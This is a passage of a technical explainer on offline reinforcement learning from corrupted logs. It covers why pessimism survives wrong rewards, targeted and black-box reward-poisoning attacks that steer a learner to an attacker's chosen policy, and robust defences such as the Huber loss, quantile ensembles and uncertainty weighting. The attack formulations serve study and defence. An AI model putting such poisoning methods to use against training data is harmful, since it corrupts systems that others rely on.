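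The effect holds even when the rewards favour falling. If the negated reward is −3 per step and γ is 0.99, staying upright forever is worth −300. If an algorithm valued a fall at zero, its policy would fall at once, but a pessimistic algorithm can value a fall below −300 because the log does not cover it. The settings for ATAC and PSPI allowed value estimates as low as twice the worst possible return, which would be −600 here.

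In the formal version, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem. If $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward and μ is the distribution of states and actions in the log, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\big(\mu(s_t,a_t)=0\big)\Big]\le 0.$$

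The second expectation counts the discounted steps that the policy spends outside the data, so the constraint requires the policy to stay inside the data permanently. If every policy that does this earns a high true return, the choice among them hardly matters, so $\tilde r$ hardly matters either. Li and colleagues say that such a log has a positive data bias. Their theorem also requires the log to cover the states and actions of an optimal policy, and it does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that satisfies the constraint.

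Behaviour cloning lacks this long-term view, so an action it copies from the data can still lead to a state where the recording stopped. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, a pessimistic algorithm reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards, while a policy that imitated the same data failed.

### Where this protection fails

A log with many different ways of surviving gives much less protection against wrong rewards. On the medium-replay log, ATAC fell from 99.4 with true rewards to 48.1 with negated ones, and PSPI fell from 99.1 to 31.0. Li and colleagues conclude that when good rewards are unavailable, more diverse data can make the policy worse.

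We can infer little about the effect of wrong rewards from the low scores of IQL and CQL on that log, because removing the falls was enough to ruin both methods. Even with true rewards, IQL scored only 6.1 and CQL 4.4 once the falls were gone. Li and colleagues suspect that training became less stable without the records that mark the end of an episode.

HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so the robot has no early termination to avoid. On the medium-replay log, CQL scored 48.2 with true rewards and between 32.4 and 34.2 with wrong ones. On the medium-expert log, it scored 75.2 with true rewards and 81.2 with zero rewards, but only 42.4 with negated rewards. Every algorithm reached expert level with wrong rewards when the HalfCheetah log came entirely from an expert, since staying near that data amounts to copying the expert.

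The protection also depends on how a log records the ends of episodes. If the log includes falls and marks them as endings, falling counts as behaviour that the data support, with no penalty afterwards, so Li and colleagues removed those records. They made the opposite change in their 15 robot-arm tasks, ending each episode at success so that reaching the goal looked like a state the arm could stay in forever. Without that change, successful and failed episodes would have had the same length, and the logs would generally have had no positive bias.

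These results somewhat overstate how well a user could expect to do in practice. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each log and each wrong reward, and chose the settings with the best score under the true reward. A user who has only false rewards could not compute that score. Staying close to the data can also preserve its faults. If physicians in the log consistently undertreated one group of patients, correcting the rewards might not be enough to change what the policy learns.

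### Small, targeted changes

An attacker with a particular policy in mind can do a great deal with small changes. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and looks for the smallest change to the recorded rewards $\mathbf r^0$ that makes the learner adopt it:

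$$\min_{\mathbf r}\ \|\mathbf r-\mathbf r^0\|_\alpha\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\eta\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and all } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s).$$

The margin η is a small positive number that rules out ties. With α = 2, the attack's size is the square root of the summed squared changes. With α = 1, it is the sum of their absolute values, which favours changing few records. The learner here averages the recorded rewards for each state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded next states, and computes the best policy for the resulting model. Given the target policy, Q depends linearly on the rewards, so the problem is convex and standard software can find the best attack.

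The attacker can always find rewards that make the learner prefer the target actions, by choosing a table of Q values in which those actions have the highest values and using the Bellman equation to compute the rewards that produce it. Suppose there are two states, staying earns a reward of 1, moving earns 0, and γ is 0.9. Staying then has a Q value of 10 and moving has 9. Swapping the two rewards in each state swaps the Q values, so the learner always moves.

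Ma and colleagues also bound how much the attacker must change the rewards. Let Δ be the largest amount by which another action's Q value exceeds that of the target action in any state, plus the margin. If the attacker minimises the largest single change, that change lies between (1 − γ)Δ/2 and (1 + γ)Δ/2, however many records there are. Small changes can therefore be enough when the target actions are nearly as good as the best ones.

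In a larger test, a simulated vehicle learned to steer from 400 records, and the attack sent it to a destination one unit away from the original. Measured with α = 2, the changes had a total size of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. A typical reward had a size of 5.6 and changed by about 0.04. With α = 1, the attacker needed to alter only 10 of the 400 rewards. In a grid world, raising one reward at the goal by 3.27 was enough to send the agent through two cells that carried a penalty, because the gain from arriving sooner now outweighed it.

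These attacks have advantages that a real attacker may lack. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, none of the learners is pessimistic, and in the grid worlds the log covers every action in every state. The vehicle's learner fits a quadratic reward model with few parameters, so a small coordinated change can shift the whole model. The target policy was also close to the original, since the attack altered the constant part of the steering rule but barely changed its response to position and speed.

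### Attacks on deep offline methods

*COPA* (2022) still described poisoning an offline dataset without knowing the learning algorithm as an open problem. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attack deep offline methods without that knowledge. They assume only that the learner will find nearly the best policy among those the data support. The attacker then has to make a bad supported policy look better than all the good ones.

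The "policy contrast attack" first trains a bad policy on the log with all rewards reversed. Further training yields five good policies. The attacker raises the reward of each record whose action is close to the bad policy's, and replaces the reward with a low value where the action is close to a good policy's. The largest single change and the total change match those of reversing 30% of the rewards at random, so any difference in effect comes from which records are changed and how. In the experiments, the attacker always trained with a different algorithm from the learner's.

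TD3+BC maximises Q values while staying close to the recorded actions. All scores in the table are averages of five runs.

| Log and learner | Clean | 30% reversed at random | Policy contrast | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
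| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

Random reversal does little harm in the first five rows, as the factor of 0.4 would suggest. It lowers their total by 3.5%, compared with 25% for the policy contrast attack. In the last row, however, CQL loses more to random reversal than to the targeted attack. CQL's penalty on unseen actions stays the same size while the rewards shrink, which may have made the method too conservative, but the experiment does not test this.

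The policy contrast attack isn't always the strongest, either. An older attack that promotes a randomly chosen policy reduced IQL's score on HalfCheetah to 1.7, almost as low as reversing every reward did. On another log, Hopper medium-expert, the policy contrast attack harmed all four algorithms that Xu and colleagues tested. AWAC, which trains its policy by weighted imitation as IQL does, was harmed least.

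The last column of the table shows roughly how much reward poisoning can affect each learner. On Walker2d medium, CQL still scores 67.7 with every reward reversed, which looks like the survival effect. But Li and colleagues got only 14.5 from CQL with negated rewards on a log of the same type, after removing the falls. The two studies' clean scores were almost identical (81.4 and 81.8), so the difference probably comes from how they prepared the data or tuned the method. It would be unwise to rely on this protection without testing it on the log being used.

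The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reward poisoning attacks on cooperative multi-agent learning and on reward models trained from human feedback.

### Robust averages

Many defences against bad rewards replace the ordinary average with one that extreme values affect less. Suppose that nine records of the same treatment have rewards of 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4 and −30. The last is a typing error that drags the mean down to −0.7. The median of means splits the records into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Three groups of three, in the order given, have averages of 2.7, 3.0 and −7.7, so the result is 2.7. A truncated mean counts any value whose magnitude exceeds a threshold as zero. With a threshold of 10, it also gives 2.7.

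Statisticians developed these estimators for heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are genuine but so frequent that an ordinary average converges slowly. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) applies both estimators to reinforcement learning with live interaction, where most earlier algorithms had assumed bounded or light-tailed noise. Its Heavy-DQN method extends the idea to deep networks.

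In offline learning with continuous states, hardly any state occurs twice, so there may be no repeated rewards to group. An algorithm can apply the same principle to value functions by fitting a separate estimate to each part of the log and taking the median. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) combines the median of means with offline learning in two methods, ROAM for evaluating a given policy and ROOM for finding a better one. The approach also estimates uncertainty, which ROOM uses for pessimism. Both methods outperformed existing ones on logs with heavy-tailed rewards.

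Corruption is a different problem from heavy-tailed noise, and estimators designed for heavy tails only partly work against it. With a corruption rate of 30%, about two thirds of all groups of three rewards contain at least one false reward, so the median of the group means is no longer taken over mostly clean groups. Truncation cannot detect a reward of 3 that an attacker has changed to −3, because neither value is extreme. It can also discard a large, rare but genuine reward, such as the one for reaching the goal of a maze.

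Using the median instead of the mean would help in the two-drug example. Drug A's median would stay at 3 until the attacker had reversed 15 of its 30 rewards, whereas reversing 6 was enough to make the mean misleading. But the attacker can still concentrate on an action with few records, and the lower bound that Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved holds even for attackers who change only rewards.

All of these defences rely on the other fields being correct. A robust average compares rewards for the same action in similar states. If a faulty cuff records a blood pressure of 60 for healthy patients, their rewards are accurate and don't stand out, but including them still makes the average for that group wrong. The survival effect relies on recorded states and next states to show which behaviour stays within the data, and false records could make a fall look like a safe step.

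Limiting r also doesn't affect the other term of the Bellman target, γV(s'). For a robot that receives a reward of 3 per step with γ = 0.99, V is about 300. A false next state that shows the robot on the ground can lower the target by almost 300, ten times the largest reward that the random recipe draws.

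## Why do altered next states do so much damage?

The Bellman target r + γV(s') depends on the value of V at the recorded next state. A false reward adds an error of fixed size to the target, but a false next state makes the algorithm evaluate V at the wrong state, where V may be very inaccurate.

The hopper in the earlier example earns 3 per step, with γ = 0.99 and V(s') = 300, so the correct target is 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300. The random recipe adds noise to each joint angle and speed in s' separately, which can produce a combination that appears nowhere in the log. IQL fits V only at the recorded states s, so the network has to extrapolate at the altered point, and the training loss doesn't correct its error there. If the network outputs 100, the target becomes 102, which is 198 too low.

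The squared loss moves Q(s, a) towards the average target of similar records. If ten records share one estimate and only this one is false, Q falls by about 20. V(s) is an expectile of Q over the recorded actions, so it falls too. The record one step earlier in the episode is accurate, but its next state is s, so its target is now too low by up to 0.99 × 20. Each further step back multiplies the error by 0.99, so 37% of it would remain 100 steps earlier.

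Training one estimate on another in this way is called bootstrapping. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, give the general result. If training leaves an error $e_i$ in the Bellman equation at step i, the value estimate is

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,(r_i-e_i)\Big],$$

which is the expected return minus the discounted sum of all later errors. A constant error of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

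Bootstrapping alone doesn't explain why false next states hurt IQL so much more than false rewards do, because errors in rewards travel backwards by the same route. A false reward of −30 is still −30 after 3 million training steps, but the error caused by a false next state ŝ' is γ(V(ŝ') − V(s')), which changes whenever V changes. A drift in the extrapolated values alters Q, which alters V, which then alters the next targets.

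### Heavy-tailed targets

Yang, Zhong and colleagues looked for the effect in the distribution of the Bellman targets. They trained IQL for 3 million steps on Hopper and Walker2d logs, collected 2,048 samples, and computed the kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

$$\kappa=\frac{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (X_i-\bar X)^4}{\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (X_i-\bar X)^2\Big)^2}.$$

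Kurtosis is sensitive to a few extreme values because it uses the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean. For example, nine targets of 10 and one of −90 have a mean of 0, a variance of 900 and a kurtosis of 8.1, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

False next states raised the kurtosis well above that of clean data, while false rewards barely changed the shape of the distribution. The small effect of false rewards is plausible, since even the largest random reward is small compared with a running hopper's targets. Across the logs compared, higher kurtosis generally went with a much lower return.

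That correlation can't establish the cause. The samples come from the end of training, when IQL had already failed on the worst logs. A value function that had failed for some other reason might produce extreme targets too. Yang, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that many factors may contribute. Better evidence comes from changing the loss so that extreme targets matter less and seeing whether the return recovers.

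*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* follows up this finding by measuring the kurtosis of the trained policy, using 5,000 samples from Hopper after 2 million training steps. It also attributes heavy tails in the targets mainly to false next states, but reports that every kind of corruption gave the policy heavy tails, which were heavier than those of the targets. On clean data the policy's kurtosis was about 0.3. The formula above cannot give a value below 1, so this is presumably excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution.

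Heavy tails in the policy do little harm in the standard test, because that test always uses the policy's most probable action. They matter more if the policy later explores online, since it then sometimes tries poor actions.

### The Huber loss

With a squared loss, the influence of a record grows in proportion to its error. In the example with ten targets, the best estimate under squared loss is the mean, 0, which is far from all ten of them. Yang, Zhong and colleagues replace the squared error in IQL's loss for Q with the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics:

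$$\ell_\delta(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x^2}{2\delta} & \text{if } |x|\le\delta,\\[2mm] |x|-\dfrac{\delta}{2} & \text{if } |x|>\delta.\end{cases}$$

Here x is the difference between the target and Q(s, a). The slope of the loss is x/δ for errors up to δ and stays at 1 or −1 for larger ones, so a target that is wrong by 100 has no more influence than one wrong by δ.

With δ = 1, the estimate m for the ten targets lies just below 10. The nine correct targets each pull it up with a force of 10 − m, and the false one pulls it down with a force of 1. These balance when

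$$9\,(10-m)=1,\qquad m=10-\tfrac19\approx 9.89.$$

For other thresholds δ, the estimate is 10 − δ/9, so δ = 3 gives 9.67. At δ = 90 the estimate is 0 again, because the loss is quadratic over the whole range of the data.

Adding the Huber loss to IQL made it much more robust to false next states. When Yang, Zhong and colleagues removed components from their full method, Robust IQL, they found that the Huber loss helped more against false rewards and next states than against false states and actions. With random next states, Robust IQL has a mean score of 57.6 and IQL has 18.6. On Hopper, the scores are 51.5 and 1.3. Heavy tails therefore seem to be a cause of the failure, although Robust IQL also includes other changes. The benefit may be specific to corrupted data, since Yang, Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which the Huber loss did no better than squared error on MinAtar, a set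 of miniature Atari games.

The paper is inconsistent about the effect of δ. Under its formula, a larger δ brings the loss closer to squared error, but the effect is reversed in its discussion of the tuning experiments, where δ = 0.1 behaves most like ordinary IQL and larger values move towards absolute error. The two descriptions would agree if the code used something like the inverse of δ. In the tuning experiments, with all four fields corrupted, δ = 1 was generally best or nearly so, and δ = 3 was slightly worse. The code's convention is worth checking before reusing the published settings, because the two conventions coincide at δ = 1 but differ greatly at 0.1 or 3.

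### What the guarantee requires

Yang, Zhong and colleagues also prove that Huber regression can recover the correct target from heavy-tailed data. They hold V fixed and write each recorded target as its true expected value plus noise:

$$r+\gamma V(s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(\tilde s)\big]+\xi .$$

The noise ξ must have a mean of zero and a finite moment of order 1 + ν for some ν > 0, which means that $\mathbb{E}|\xi|^{1+\nu}$ is finite. Its variance may be infinite. The largest error in the estimated Q function over all states and actions is then of order

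$$N^{-\min\{\nu/(1+\nu),\,1/2\}}.$$

If the variance is finite, ν is at least 1 and the error shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, the usual rate for an average. With ν = 0.5 it shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many records instead of 100 times as many.

An attack need not satisfy the zero-mean condition. The standard adversary searches for a next state with a low Q value, so its errors tend to have the same sign. Random noise can also violate the condition, because V is not linear. The noise added to s' averages zero, but when a hopper is in a good posture, almost any change of posture lowers V. If the recipe alters 30% of the next states and V is 100 lower at the altered points on average, the mean recorded target is about 30 too low. An estimator that converges to the mean of the recorded targets will converge to this wrong value, and a larger log will not correct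 it.

In this example, a small, fixed threshold does much better than the guarantee would suggest. If the correct targets for an action agree closely, the Huber estimate with δ = 1 settles where 0.7 times its error equals 0.3, so it is only 0.43 too low. The small δ protects the estimate by making it behave almost like a median rather than the mean.

*Adaptive Huber Regression* (Sun, Zhou and Fan, 2017) proves the theorem behind the guarantee for linear regression, with a threshold that grows with the sample size. If the noise has finite variance, the threshold grows as √N, so 100 times as much data calls for a threshold ten times as large. A fixed threshold leaves a bias when the noise is asymmetric, and the paper's bound on this bias falls only as $\delta^{-\nu}$. Sun and colleagues mean robustness to heavy tails, which they distinguish from robustness in Huber's contamination model. That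 model, where part of the data comes from some other distribution, fits false records better.

Other work on the Huber loss confirms that the threshold has to adapt. In *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression*, Feng and Wu (2020) study functions with no fixed parametric form. They show that a method can be consistent in the usual sense for the Huber loss and still fail to learn the mean, unless its threshold depends on the sample size and the moments of the noise. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) extends the analysis to deep neural networks. A larger threshold reduces the bias there too, but when the variance is infinite, the statistical error grows in proportion to the threshold instead of its square root. Once the threshold is far above the typical largest error, the estimator behaves like least squares. In the corruption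 experiments, Yang, Zhong and colleagues chose δ from 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3 by performance, with no rule linking it to N.

Whether to aim for the mean depends on whether the extreme target is an error. If the target of −90 is a filing error, 10 is the right answer. But it could also record a death after a treatment that usually works. The true expected value is then 0, and the Huber estimate of 9.89 makes a dangerous drug look almost as good as a safe one. This problem mostly doesn't arise with the simulated robots, because the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Patients' outcomes vary much more, so a loss that works well on the simulators may hide real risks in a treatment log.

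The proof also simplifies the learning problem by giving every state-action pair its own parameter. The theorem of Sun and colleagues then requires every pair to appear in the log, which is impossible with continuous states. The result covers only a single regression with V held fixed, so it does not bound the errors that build up as V and Q are trained on each other's estimates.

### Taking the lower of two estimates

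IQL's use of two Q functions turned out to make the damage from false next states worse. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced this technique, clipped double Q-learning, to prevent overestimation in online learning. Their method trains two Q functions and puts the lower estimate in the target:

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

Taking the minimum makes the estimates too low instead. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the minimum as a way to make targets consistently too pessimistic, so that positive errors cannot accumulate. Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimates much less harmful than overestimates, because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so these low values tend not to spread. They also note that the method usefully favours states whose values are more certain, because the expected minimum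 of several estimates falls as their variance rises.

This side effect acts as a defence against corrupted data. The Q functions' estimates tend to differ more for corrupted records, so taking the minimum lowers the values of these records and reduces their weight in the policy. Yang, Zhong and colleagues tested this on Hopper and Walker2d by training a version of IQL with only one Q function. It did notably worse in most settings with false states, actions or rewards, but better with false next states. With false next states, the ordinary version's average Q value on Hopper kept falling and became hugely negative.

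A short calculation shows how quickly the penalty can build up. If the two estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, their minimum lies on average

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

below the mean. When IQL repeats this reduction at every step of bootstrapping, the total bias B satisfies B = 0.56σ + γB, so

$$B=\frac{0.56\,\sigma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99, B is 56σ. For the hopper with a true value of 300, a disagreement of σ = 5 lowers the estimate by about 280, to about 20. With σ = 10, the estimate is about −260, even though every true reward is positive.

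This bias is limited if σ stays constant, but the estimates can fall without limit if σ grows with their size. If σ is a fraction k of the estimate's size, each round of bootstrapping multiplies large negative values by roughly 0.99 + 0.56k. This factor exceeds 1 when k is above about 0.018, so a disagreement of 2% would be enough for runaway growth. The calculation leaves out two things that slow the fall. Both Q functions train on the same records, so their errors are not independent, and IQL's expectile favours the higher values among the recorded actions. But it shows how a small, useful penalty can become destructive when heavy-tailed targets keep the two Q functions from agreeing.

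Fujimoto and colleagues' reasoning about underestimates does not apply to IQL. In their method, a policy chooses the action whose value enters the target, so it can avoid actions with low estimates. IQL instead computes V from the logged actions. If taking the minimum lowers the estimates of all the logged actions in a state, V also falls, and the low value enters the targets of earlier states.

The same mechanism may explain why the minimum is safer when only s is false. The minimum then mainly lowers V at the false states, which seldom appear among the accurate next states of other records. When s' is false, the extreme targets belong to true states, which do appear as next states in other records.

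### Using a quantile instead of the minimum

Yang, Zhong and colleagues keep the penalty but make it adjustable. They train K Q functions, sort their estimates for a recorded action from lowest to highest, and take the value at position α(K − 1) + 1, interpolating if the position falls between two estimates. If five estimates are 40, 90, 95, 100 and 105, then α = 0 gives the minimum, 40. At α = 0.1 the position is 1.4 and the value is 60. At α = 0.25 the value is 90, the second lowest estimate, and at α = 0.5 it is 95, the median. Clipped double Q-learning is the special case where K = 2 and α = 0.

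If the estimates are normal with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the position is a whole number, the expected value of the quantile is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_\alpha]\approx m-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)(K-1)+0.625}{K+0.25}\right)\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A smaller α gives a larger penalty, and so does a larger K when α is below 0.5. Yang, Zhong and colleagues measured the gap between the ensemble's mean and its quantile and found that it was larger for corrupted records than for clean ones.

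The quantile replaces the lower Q value in IQL's loss for V, so uncertain records contribute lower values. It also replaces Q in the advantage, so the policy gives these records less weight.

When errors are normally distributed, the quantile is not necessarily less pessimistic than the minimum of two Q functions. It helps more when one of the Q functions is far off. The table gives a calculated comparison of the settings. The last column assumes that each Q function has an independent 10% chance of giving a wildly low estimate, and shows how often such an estimate affects the result.

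| Setting | Position | Penalty with normal errors | Affected by a wild estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2, α = 0 | 1 | 0.56σ | 19% |
| K = 3, α = 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.42σ | 27% |
| K = 5, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.90σ | 41% |
| K = 5, α = 0.25 | 2 | 0.50σ | 8% |
| K = 5, α = 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1% |

With five Q functions and α = 0.25, the penalty is nearly the same as with clipped double Q-learning, but a wild estimate affects the result less than half as often. Lowering α to 0.1 increases both the penalty and the exposure to wild estimates, although interpolation gives the lowest estimate only 60% of the weight.

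The published settings broadly follow this pattern. With all four fields corrupted, α = 0.1 worked best, but Yang, Zhong and colleagues recommend a larger value, such as 0.25, when only next states are corrupted. On Hopper, where IQL had collapsed, they used the median of five for both random and adversarial next states. The median has no penalty when the errors are symmetric, so the best setting they found for the most affected robot removed IQL's built-in pessimism. On HalfCheetah, where IQL had performed better, they used α = 0.1 against adversarial next states.

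Much of the recovery probably comes from the Huber loss. When Yang, Zhong and colleagues put clipped double Q-learning back into Robust IQL and kept the Huber loss, the change mattered less for false rewards and next states than for false states and actions. The Huber loss may already have reduced the disagreement that drives the values down, which would explain the difference. The quantile also leaves the loss for the Q functions unchanged, so corrupted and clean records still train them with equal weight, whereas uncertainty weighting changes those weights.

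## How does weighting by uncertainty protect against corrupted rewards and transitions?

Uncertainty weighting limits the influence of records whose states and actions have few others like them in the data, whereas the Huber loss limits the influence of records whose targets are far from the current estimate. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adapted uncertainty weighting from online learning to fixed logs and proved a guarantee for false rewards and next states.

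### Measuring corruption by its effect on the target

The analysis uses episodes of H steps without discounting, and scales the rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1. Let g be the value function for the following step. The expected Bellman target in the true environment is

$$(\mathcal T g)(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+g(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

and $\mathcal T_i g$ is the same expectation after an attacker has interfered with record i. The corruption of that record is the gap

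$$\zeta_i=(\mathcal T g)(s_i,a_i)-(\mathcal T_i g)(s_i,a_i).$$

The cumulative corruption ζ is the sum of $|\zeta_i|$ over all n episodes and H steps. If an attack lowers a patient's expected reward by 0.1 and leads to a next state worth 0.2 less, it adds 0.3 to ζ. Zero-mean noise that affects only the reward adds nothing, because the expected target stays the same.

This definition covers corrupted rewards and next states because both are part of the target. It does not cover corrupted states, because it compares two targets for the same recorded pair (s, a) and assumes that pair is correct. One could treat a pair with a corrupted state as having the wrong target, but the weights and the coverage condition would then depend on states that were never visited.

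The attacker in this model changes the reward and next state during data collection, before the collector sees them, so the episode continues from the altered state. In the standard test, researchers instead edit the logged data after collection ends.

### From uncertainty to weights

In ordinary least squares, a record unlike all the others has high leverage, which means that the fitted function follows its target closely. Ye and colleagues measure how unusual a record is by its uncertainty. Let z = (s, a), and let Δ be the difference between any two functions that the algorithm can fit. The uncertainty is the largest value, over all such pairs, of a ratio that compares Δ at one record with Δ over the whole log:

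$$u_i=\max_{\Delta}\left(\frac{\Delta(z_i)^2}{\lambda+\sum_j \Delta(z_j)^2/\sigma_j^2}\right)^{1/2},$$

where λ is a positive constant. The value is large if two functions can nearly agree on the log as a whole and still differ at $z_i$. For a linear function of a feature vector φ, it is at most

$$\sqrt{\phi_i^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i},\qquad \Lambda=\sum_j \phi_j\phi_j^\top/\sigma_j^2.$$

The inverse square of this expression is the effective number of records in the direction of $\phi_i$. For example, 100 identical records with features of length 1 have an uncertainty of 0.1 each, and a record with no others like it has an uncertainty of 1.

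The regression multiplies each record's squared error by the weight $1/\sigma_i^2$, where

$$\sigma_i^2=\max\big(1,\;u_i/\alpha\big).$$

Records with an uncertainty below α keep their full weight, and the others get a weight of $\alpha/u_i$. (This α is unrelated to the quantile in Robust IQL.) The weights limit how much harm a record can do if its target is false, but they cannot detect corruption, because neither formula uses the recorded reward or next state.

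The weights and uncertainties depend on each other, so the algorithm computes them iteratively. It starts with every $\sigma_i^2$ at 1, computes the uncertainties, updates the weights, and repeats until no $\sigma_i^2$ more than doubles in a round. Reducing a record's weight leaves less evidence in its direction, which can only raise the uncertainties and lower the weights further. The process converges because the weights cannot fall below a positive limit. The proof only requires the weights to be within a factor of 2 of the exact solution.

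### A rare record loses its leverage

Consider a model with one parameter w, in which the correct target is wφ and the true w is 0.2. The log has 100 common records with φ = 0.1 and a correct target of 0.02. It also has one rare record with φ = 1 and a correct target of 0.2, which an attacker changes to 1, so ζ is 0.8. Ordinary least squares gives

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum\phi_i y_i}{\sum\phi_i^2}=\frac{0.2+1}{1+1}=0.6,$$

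three times the true value.

Now set α to 0.1 and ignore λ. In the first round, the rare record has an uncertainty of 1/√2 = 0.71, so its σ² rises to 7.1. In the second round, its uncertainty is 0.94 and its σ² is 9.4. This is less than double the previous value, so the iteration stops. The common records have uncertainties below 0.1 and keep their full weight. The rare record's weight is 1/9.4 = 0.107, and the estimate becomes

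$$\hat w=\frac{0.2+0.107\times 1}{1+0.107}=0.28.$$

An attacker could also spread the same total corruption over the common records by raising each of their targets by 0.008.

| Where the attacker spends ζ = 0.8 | Error in w, ordinary regression | Error in w, weighted regression |
|---|---|---|
| On the rare record | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Evenly over the 100 common records | 0.04 | 0.07 |

In ordinary regression, attacking the rare record does ten times as much damage as attacking the common ones. Weighting by uncertainty makes the two attacks almost equally damaging. The attack on the common records becomes somewhat more harmful, because the rare record, which that attack leaves accurate, does less to correct the estimate.

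### Weighted regression with a pessimistic bonus

The full algorithm, CR-PEVI, works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step h, it computes the weights and fits a function $\hat f_h$ to the targets by weighted regression. It then subtracts a penalty, called a bonus in the literature:

$$f_h(s,a)=\max\big(0,\;\hat f_h(s,a)-\beta_h\,b_h(s,a)\big).$$

Here $b_h$ applies essentially the same uncertainty formula to any state and action, including those outside the log. The policy chooses the action with the highest $f_h$, and the targets for the preceding step use that value. Uncertainty therefore both reduces the influence of unusual records on the fit and makes the policy avoid actions with little support in the log.

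The multiplier $\beta_h$ must be large enough to cover the possible error of the fit. Let $\mathcal N$ be the covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. In a single-step problem, the multiplier is of order $\sqrt{\zeta+\ln\mathcal N}$ for ordinary regression and $\alpha\zeta+\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N}$ for weighted regression. If $\ln\mathcal N$ is 10 and $\zeta$ is 10,000, the first expression is about 100. Choosing $\alpha=\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N}/\zeta$ keeps the second at 6.3 for any $\zeta$. However, lower weights increase the uncertainty $b_h$, which $\beta_h$ multiplies.

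*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) describes how unweighted regression can do harm in online learning. On some linear problems with K rounds and total corruption ω, a standard unweighted method loses at least about ω√K, capped at order K. With ω = 50 and K = 10,000, that lower bound is about 5,000. Weighted methods can reduce the dependence on corruption to a term proportional to ω.

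### The guarantee and its coverage assumption

Let C measure how well the log covers the environment. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected return of CR-PEVI's policy falls short of the optimum by at most

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln\mathcal N}{C\,n}}+\frac{\zeta}{C\,n}.$$

The first term is the usual error from limited data. If ζ grows no faster than √n, the bound has the same order as for clean data. The corruption term goes to zero if ζ grows more slowly than n, as in the guarantee for IQL.

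For linear models with d features and good coverage, C is of order 1/d and the bound becomes

$$\frac{H\,d^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{d\,\zeta}{n}.$$

The corruption term nearly matches a lower bound that Ye and colleagues adapted from Zhang, Chen and colleagues. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the term is about 0.1 when ζ = 100 and about 1 when ζ = 1,000. The best possible return is 1, so the bound is useless at the larger ζ.

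The abstract of the paper describes the coverage assumption as single-policy coverage, which means that the log need only cover the states and actions of an optimal policy. This fits a first version of the bound, whose coverage coefficient depends on the weights. But if records that the optimal policy relies on lose most of their weight, that coefficient could become large. To remove the weights from the result, Ye and colleagues assume a "well-explored dataset", in which any two functions f and f' in the class satisfy

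$$\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\big[(f(z)-f'(z))^2\big]\;\ge\; C\,\max_z|f(z)-f'(z)|^2.$$

Two functions that differ anywhere must therefore differ noticeably on the logged data, even if they differ only on actions that a good policy would never take, so *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) lists the result under uniform coverage.

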